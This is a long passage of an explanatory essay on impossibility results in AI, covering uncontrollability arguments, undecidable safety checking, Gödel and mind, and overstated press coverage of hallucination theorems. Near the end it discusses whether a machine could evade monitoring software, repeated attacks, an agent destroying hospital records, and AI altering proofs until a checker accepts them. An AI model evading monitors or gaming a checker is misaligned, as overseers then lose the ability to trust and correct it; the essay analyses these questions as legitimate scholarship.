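Brcic and Yampolskiy list more than 40 impossibility results and conjectures relevant to AI. They sort them into five groups by obstacle: limits on deduction, on learning from limited experience, on telling different causes apart, on satisfying several goals at once, and on computing with limited resources. They conclude that a 100% guarantee of safety is impossible, partly because of undecidability and partly because nobody knows the exact laws of the physical world. Even a flawless proof describes a model of the machine and its surroundings, and the real hardware may fail in a way the model leaves out, as is also true of bridges and aircraft. Brcic and Yampolskiy add that probabilistic guarantees are attainable and ask how much certainty is enough.

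Yampolskiy (2020) argues for a stronger conclusion in *On Controllability of AI*, that people cannot keep full control of advanced AI and remain safe. The proof begins with an AI that follows every order literally and receives the order "Disobey!" The AI can obey this order only by disobeying, and if it disobeys the order it has also failed to follow it, so Yampolskiy concludes that the AI is not under control in either case.

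This shows only that nothing can carry out every order if contradictory orders count. Even a perfectly disciplined soldier would fail the same test, and being unable to give this order takes away no useful control. The later survey marks the uncontrollability result as proved "under degenerate conditions" and includes the remark that the same proof would apply to control over people and even to self-control.

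Yampolskiy also considers AI with more discretion. Told to stop a car, an AI might brake in the middle of the highway, pull over at the first safe place, or drive to a rest stop because it infers that the passenger needs one. An AI with full discretion might take the passenger to the gym without any order. Yampolskiy argues that each step gives up some control in exchange for safety, and that no point on this scale guarantees both. This trade-off is plausible, but it is not a theorem. Yampolskiy accepts that a compromise could be very useful and carry only limited risk, and that a tic-tac-toe program is fully controllable.

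Whether the lack of a safety proof justifies stopping AI development depends on how much risk to accept. Yampolskiy holds that "Safer AI" is the best people can hope for, and that it is not enough when human survival is at stake. *There is no Proof that AI can be Controlled*, the publisher's announcement of a later book by Yampolskiy, reports his view that nobody should develop AI without such a proof. But safety is uncertain whether the chance of catastrophe is one in ten or one in a trillion. Undecidability doesn't show which is closer to the truth, so the case for stopping has to rest on other evidence about the size of the risk.

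### Better checkers and human reviewers

Giving the checker more resources does not make the problem decidable. The proof applies to any checker that is a program. As with the diagonal argument about hallucination, that includes both a model with a code interpreter and a group of 10,000 agents. With more time, the checker can settle more cases, since running each program T for a trillion steps identifies every one that stops by then. But if T is still running, the checker cannot tell from that run alone whether T will stop later or never stop.

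Human reviewers face the same limit if they follow fixed rules. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a person with paper, pencil and eraser, "subject to strict discipline", is in effect a universal machine. If a company wrote a manual that let its reviewers correctly judge every program, a programmer could turn the manual into software that would solve the halting problem.

People are also hard to predict. A person could carry out HaltHarm by hand, working through T on paper and doing something harmful if it ever finished. In remarks reported by Yuan (2021), Alfonseca compares controlling human-level AI with controlling a human being in all circumstances. Employers and courts manage without a procedure that predicts everyone's behavior. They limit what people can do alone and respond to what people do.

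Besides following rules, reviewers use judgment and may invent a new method when the old ones fail. This helps with particular programs, as it did with the five-state busy beavers. It would get around the theorem only if human thought could do something that no program can.

### Gödel and the human mind

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in a 1959 paper, *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, that the human mind can do something no machine can. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in a 1989 book, *The Emperor's New Mind*. Both start from Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem of 1931. If a consistent set of axioms includes basic arithmetic and a program can list the axioms, then some true statements about whole numbers cannot be proved from them.

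The halting problem shows why. Suppose that a set of axioms proves only true statements, and that it proves of every program that never stops that it never stops. We could then find out whether any program T stops by running T while searching through all possible proofs, until either T stopped or a proof that it never stops turned up. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so some program must run forever without the axioms being able to prove it. If T is such a program, HaltHarm is safe, but the axioms cannot prove it.

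Lucas and Penrose argue that for any theorem-proving machine, Gödel's method yields a statement that the machine cannot prove but a human mathematician can see is true. They conclude that the human mind is not a machine.

The standard answer is that Gödel's argument establishes only that the statement is true if the axioms are consistent, and a machine can prove that conditional too. To know that the statement itself is true, the mathematician has to know that the axioms are consistent. For a program complex enough to reproduce all of a person's mathematical reasoning, nobody could simply see this, and people sometimes hold contradictory beliefs. Most scholars reject the argument that Gödel's result shows mathematicians can outdo machines.

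People can face the same kind of limit. Lucas cannot consistently assert the statement "Lucas will never consistently assert this statement". Other people can, but this doesn't show that they have a power of thought that Lucas lacks. Similarly, a machine with stronger axioms can prove the statement that a weaker machine cannot, but there is then another statement that the stronger machine cannot prove.

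Incompleteness also doesn't prevent AI from proving famous theorems, such as the machine-checked Navier–Stokes result. Gödel's theorem implies that some statements can't be proved from a given set of axioms, but not that any particular famous problem is among them. The Navier–Stokes statement had a proof, and the agents found it. A human mathematician could have found it from the same axioms, and neither humans nor AI could prove a statement that doesn't follow from them.

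## How the theorems are retold in debates about capability and risk

Most people learn about these theorems from headlines, press releases and advice pages. Retellings tend to go wrong in four ways. They present a failure on at least one prompt as a failure on ordinary prompts, a limit on one component as a limit on the whole product, a theorem about another subject as one about chatbots, or a proof that something is possible as a proof that it will happen.

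The public debate about whether hallucination can be fixed began before the proofs were published. In June 2023 Ganesh Bagler, a computer scientist who was trying to get AI to invent recipes, asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about hallucinated ingredients. Altman was optimistic, according to Fortune (2023). The linguist Emily Bender took the opposite view, and TechRadar's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots will never stop making stuff up* quotes her as saying "This isn't fixable". Kalai and Vempala released their paper that November, and Xu and colleagues released theirs in January 2024, which gave people who shared Bender's view proofs to cite.

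### From some prompts to ordinary ones

The body of Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating* (April 2024) correctly describes the theorem of Xu and colleagues as a proof that some solvable problems will always be beyond a given model. The researchers themselves overstated the result when they told the magazine that for any model "there is a part of the real world that it cannot learn". They had proved this only for some formal world. De Vries's personal blog post *Researchers show that hallucination is inevitable* repeats their reasoning that the formal world is part of the real one.

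The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati told the magazine that the proof appears accurate but is too broad to explain particular errors, since models also hallucinate on simple requests.

The magazine also covered Kalai and Vempala's theorem, but described calibration as a process that developers apply to a model. In the theorem, calibration is a property of the model's output, and pretraining tends to produce it without a separate step.

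The later paper by Kalai and colleagues was retold even less accurately. In a summary published on OpenAI's website on September 5, 2025, they listed "Hallucinations are inevitable" among common misconceptions and answered, "They are not, because language models can abstain when uncertain." Thirteen days later, Computerworld ran the headline "OpenAI Admits AI Hallucinations Are Mathematically Inevitable, Not Just Engineering Flaws". Mind Matters' *AI Will Keep Hallucinating, says OpenAI* (2025) relied on Computerworld for the same claim. By October 20, the claim had reached library guidance. On the Illinois Institute of Technology library's website, McKissock's *Hallucinations Are Inherent to AI* (2025) cites both the OpenAI paper and the Computerworld article and concludes, "We now know that LLM hallucinations are inevitable".

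The confusion probably comes partly from another statement in OpenAI's summary, that accuracy will never reach 100% because the answers to some questions cannot be found. But a model that answers 90% of questions correctly and declines the rest has 90% accuracy and never hallucinates. heise online's *OpenAI Paper* reports both points correctly, but its headline calls hallucinations "apparently unavoidable".

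McKissock's practical advice to check the facts in AI output is sound, but it doesn't depend on the theorem. Students should check a model that is often wrong even if a better design could avoid the errors. If errors were inevitable but occurred once in a billion answers, checking every answer would waste time.

An article from the business school IMD calls hallucination "a Gödelian inevitability". Its examples include an invented financial figure, which has nothing to do with statements that a set of axioms cannot prove. The article does say that a model can remain consistent by answering "I don't know", which is close to Imamura's theorem about abstention.

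Writers can avoid much of this trouble by attributing the claim. Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025) states only that "some researchers say" the problem will never be fully fixed, which is accurate because some researchers do say so.

### From one pass to a whole system

Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations* (January 2025) is a mostly careful account of research on tasks that combine several steps. Its subtitle says that recent results suggest "a hard limit" to what language models can do.

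Some of the evidence is experimental. In early 2023, Dziri's team found that GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit multiplications right but only 4% of four-digit ones. The team then trained the older GPT-3 on 1.8 million multiplication examples. It did well on problems like those in its training, but got only 2% right when multiplying a four-digit number by a three-digit one, a combination it hadn't been trained on. Since multiplication is in TC0, these results don't show a limit on transformers.

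The Quanta article introduces the theorem of Peng and colleagues with a question about the birth date of Frédéric Chopin's father. It notes that the proof covers only models with a single layer and that its practical implications were uncertain.

The article then discusses the multi-layer theorem of Chen and colleagues and concludes that some such problems "will always be beyond the ability of transformer-based LLMs". That conclusion holds only for a model that must answer in one pass, and even then the theorem guarantees failure only on impossibly long prompts.

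The article includes good reasons for caution. Tom Goldstein's team gave a transformer extra information about each digit's position. After training on 20-digit numbers, it added 100-digit numbers with 98% accuracy, compared with about 3% without the extra information. A failure that looks like a limit of the design can therefore disappear with a small change. Haotian Ye, who worked on the proof by Feng and colleagues about written steps, explains that these steps let a transformer solve harder problems, but warns that real models may not learn to do so.

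Near the end, however, the Quanta article concludes that there are always tasks "whose complexity lies beyond a given system's abilities". The theorems concern a transformer's single pass, while a system can also write out steps or use a calculator. The conclusion is still true of such a system, but only because every computer lacks the time or memory for some problems. The article also claims that models are "fundamentally matching the patterns they've seen". That may be right, but a bound on how many bits a layer can carry doesn't support it.

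### From dynamical systems to chatbots

In 2026 Matthew Colbrook, Igor Mezić and Alexei Stepanenko published a paper in Nature Communications about learning how systems such as oceans, brains and robots change over time. They studied Koopman operator learning, which looks for quantities that follow a simple linear rule even when the system does not. For example, if a number is squared at every step, going from 3 to 9 to 81, its logarithm doubles each time.

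A University of Cambridge press release describes how the team designed mathematical systems that defeat any learning algorithm. In some, the algorithm can't determine when it has enough data. In others, the important patterns are hidden or hard to distinguish. If two systems produce the same data but require opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, no algorithm can beat a coin toss on both, however much data it has.

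The release then suggests that the same kind of instability "may also explain why AI chatbots confidently fabricate facts", because a small change in a question can lead to a different answer. This is a conjecture, not part of the theorem as the release describes it. It is also a poor explanation for many hallucinations, since a chatbot can give a wrong birthday in the first few words of its answer, before any error has had time to grow.

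Antipov (2026) reported the news to Russian readers in *У ИИ действительно нет пределов?*, under a headline announcing proof that AI will never solve some tasks. In the article itself, Antipov is more careful than the university, noting that language models are built differently and that the work does not prove that this mechanism causes chatbots' hallucinations.

The headline also leaves out the positive half of the research, in which the team developed an algorithm that calculates how far off its own results can be. On more than 40 years of Arctic sea ice data, the algorithm outperformed leading AI models while running on an ordinary laptop.

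An earlier release from the University of Cambridge reported such a theorem without overstating it. Researchers had proved that there are good neural networks that no algorithm can find from data. They said this did not make all AI inherently flawed, and Colbrook added that in some situations it is "completely fine" for an AI to make mistakes.

### From "possible" to "solved"

People exaggerate positive theorems in similar ways. A forum thread quotes the claim that researchers have "mathematically proven that transformers can solve any problem" if the models are allowed to write as many intermediate tokens as they need. One commenter, candiddevmike, replied that the same is true of people if they are allowed to think for generations.

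"Any problem" is too broad, because no number of tokens makes an undecidable problem decidable. The construction by Li and colleagues also requires different transformer weights for each circuit.

The words "as many as needed" can also mean a very large number of tokens. *PENCIL* (2025) presents a method in which a model shortens its notes as it works. For a computation of T steps that uses S units of memory, the model needs room for only about S tokens at a time, compared with about T for an ordinary chain of thought. But it still has to write about T tokens in total. Ignoring constant factors, a computation with a billion steps would take about 116 days at 100 tokens per second.

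Even a theorem's own author can leave out its conditions when summarizing it. Suzuki and colleagues proved that hallucinations *can be made* statistically negligible, given enough clean data from the right distribution. The running title of Suzuki's slides, *Hallucinations are statistically negligible*, omits this condition, although Suzuki states the claim correctly in the slides themselves. Suzuki also uses the slides to criticize a Nature news article and a Wikipedia article for assuming that hallucinations are inevitable.

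"Not inevitable" does not mean "solved", though it can likewise sound that way. In OpenAI's summary, Kalai and colleagues write that GPT-5 hallucinates less than earlier models but still does so, and that hallucination remains a challenge for all language models. They also explain why more knowledge may make it harder for a model to assess its limits. A small model with no knowledge of Māori can decline every question in the language, while one with some knowledge has to judge whether it has enough to answer. *The Mathematics of AI Safety*, from Georgia Tech, where Vempala works, promises only an account of what developers can do to "mitigate the behavior".

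### A survey that gathers the limits

The November 2025 survey by Mohsin and colleagues brings together many of these theorems. It covers hallucination, long contexts, reasoning, retrieval and models that combine text with images, and pairs proofs with measurements. Its most defensible conclusion is that search and similar methods can reduce hallucination in particular domains but cannot eliminate it everywhere.

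The inferences from theorem to practice are weaker. Mohsin and colleagues argue that every model errs on infinitely many inputs, and conclude that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional". But a model can err on infinitely many inputs and still do so too rarely for any user to see an error.

They make a similar jump from the halting problem when they write that undecidable questions, such as whether a loop will end, are ones "users naturally pose". But a user asks about one particular loop, and existing tools can often tell whether it will end.

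The basic point of the storage argument is correct. Random yes-or-no answers to every possible 40-bit question would fill about 137 gigabytes, so no smaller model could store them all. But a system can keep such facts in a database, and a model that lacks a fact does not have to invent one.

Another theorem in the survey is wrong as stated. It concerns m unrelated yes-or-no facts and gives the number of examples a learner needs to keep its error rate below ε with confidence 1 − δ. Ignoring constant factors, that number is

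(m/ε²) · log(m/δ).

The survey's proof mistakenly takes a formula for how many examples are always enough and uses it for how many are necessary. For a million facts, an error rate of 1% and 99% confidence, the formula gives about 184 billion examples. But if each example gives the right answer for a randomly chosen fact, there is a 99% chance that every fact has appeared at least once after about 18 million examples, and a learner that memorizes them then makes no errors. The survey also says that eliminating hallucination would take "exponential data", although its own formula grows only slightly faster than the number of facts.

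Mohsin and colleagues also argue that false statements in the training data, which they put at 2–3% of common web text, set a minimum hallucination rate. That may hold for facts that appear once. If a fact appears 100 times and three of those statements are wrong, a model that outputs the most common version gets it right.

The survey's measurements are better evidence of how models behave in practice. The survey reports that GPT-4's factual precision was below 40% for people whose Wikipedia pages got fewer than ten views a day, and above 90% for very popular subjects. This fits the statistical theorem about rare facts. But the measurements are of an old model answering from memory, so they don't show how a current model with search will perform.

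### Official reports and business advice

Retellings of the theorems have begun to cite official bodies. Voss (2026), in *LLM Hallucinations Proven Impossible to Fully Eliminate*, writes that the International AI Safety Report 2026 cites a 2025 proof that hallucinations cannot be eliminated under current designs. Voss does not name the proof, but infers that businesses' costs for checking AI output are "permanent, not transitional".

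That conclusion doesn't follow from a proof that the error rate is above zero. Whether checking is worthwhile depends on how often errors occur and how much harm each one does. Voss also reports that legal research tools with search still hallucinate 17% to 33% of the time. This is a much better reason to check their output, but those rates are for particular tools, and better tools could have lower ones.

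The press release for the International AI Safety Report, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, says that hallucinations "have become less common". A law firm's summary, Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, says that models still hallucinate and are less reliable in projects with many steps. Both statements can be true, and neither requires an impossibility theorem.

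*Persistent AI Hallucinations Highlight Risks in Critical Applications* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an OECD online incident monitor, calls hallucinations "unavoidable". A notice on the page warns readers not to treat the text as the official view of the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. Citing the entry as an OECD finding would give the claim an authority it does not have.

### Arguments about capability

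Vishal Sikka's remark to Wired that agents can never be reliable is one of several attempts to judge the technology as a whole by such limits. In Live Science's *Not how you build a digital mind*, Federico Nanni of the Alan Turing Institute says that "we've basically found the limits of transformers" and calls step-by-step reasoning a "trick" and "next-token prediction dressed up as a chain of thought".

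The theorems don't support dismissing language models as mere next-token predictors. If TC0 and NC1 differ, writing out intermediate steps lets a model compute more, whether or not the process resembles human reasoning. Predicting one token at a time doesn't impose a low limit on what a long sequence of predictions can compute.

The same article quotes Peiyang Song, who worked on the review of reasoning failures that prompted it. Song considers language models "clearly part of the AGI picture" but doubts that scaling alone will fix every failure, and expects that human-level reasoning may require changes such as closer integration with structured reasoning. Song bases this forecast on observed failures and does not claim impossibility. Adding a code interpreter or a proof checker is already a step toward the integration Song describes.

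Mind Matters concludes from the supposed inevitability of errors that "AI will always need human guidance". But even if every model makes mistakes, the corrections need not come from a person. Kambhampati recommends combining models with verifiers, which may be people or other programs.

Some mathematicians now use an impossibility theorem to question such verification. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) study AI systems that translate written mathematics into Lean. They prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem, measured by how many successive limits a computation needs. The halting problem needs one limit. A program can answer "never stops" and change its answer if the program it is monitoring stops, so its answer is eventually right, although nobody may know when it has become final. No finite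 number of limits is enough to resolve the ambiguities.

Bastounis and colleagues argue that OpenAI's Lean proof about Navier–Stokes does not correspond to the written proof. They are right that an AI can change an argument until Lean accepts it, so a successful check does not show that the original text was correct. This is a reason to read the written proof separately, but the theorem Lean checked still holds. If its formal statement expresses the intended question, the Lean proof settles that question.

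The infinite index is also a result about all possible texts. Mathematicians can still work out what one paper means, and they can ask its author when a sentence is ambiguous.

### Arguments about danger and control

People who worry about AI also cite limits, as Yampolskiy does in arguing that nobody can fully control an advanced system. A technology with many proven limits can still be very dangerous, though a skeptic might doubt it. Unreliability can itself cause harm, as when an agent misreads an instruction and deletes a hospital's records. Attackers can also keep trying, and an attack that works 1% of the time is almost certain to succeed at least once in 1,000 independent attempts.

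The undecidability results apply to the AI as well as to the people who want to control it. No program can predict the behavior of every other program, so people cannot build a perfect safety checker, and even a superintelligent machine could not determine in every case whether monitoring software would detect it. Neither limit shows whether people could control the machine. That would depend on things the theorems leave out, such as what the machine knows about the monitor and how much it can do before a person intervenes.
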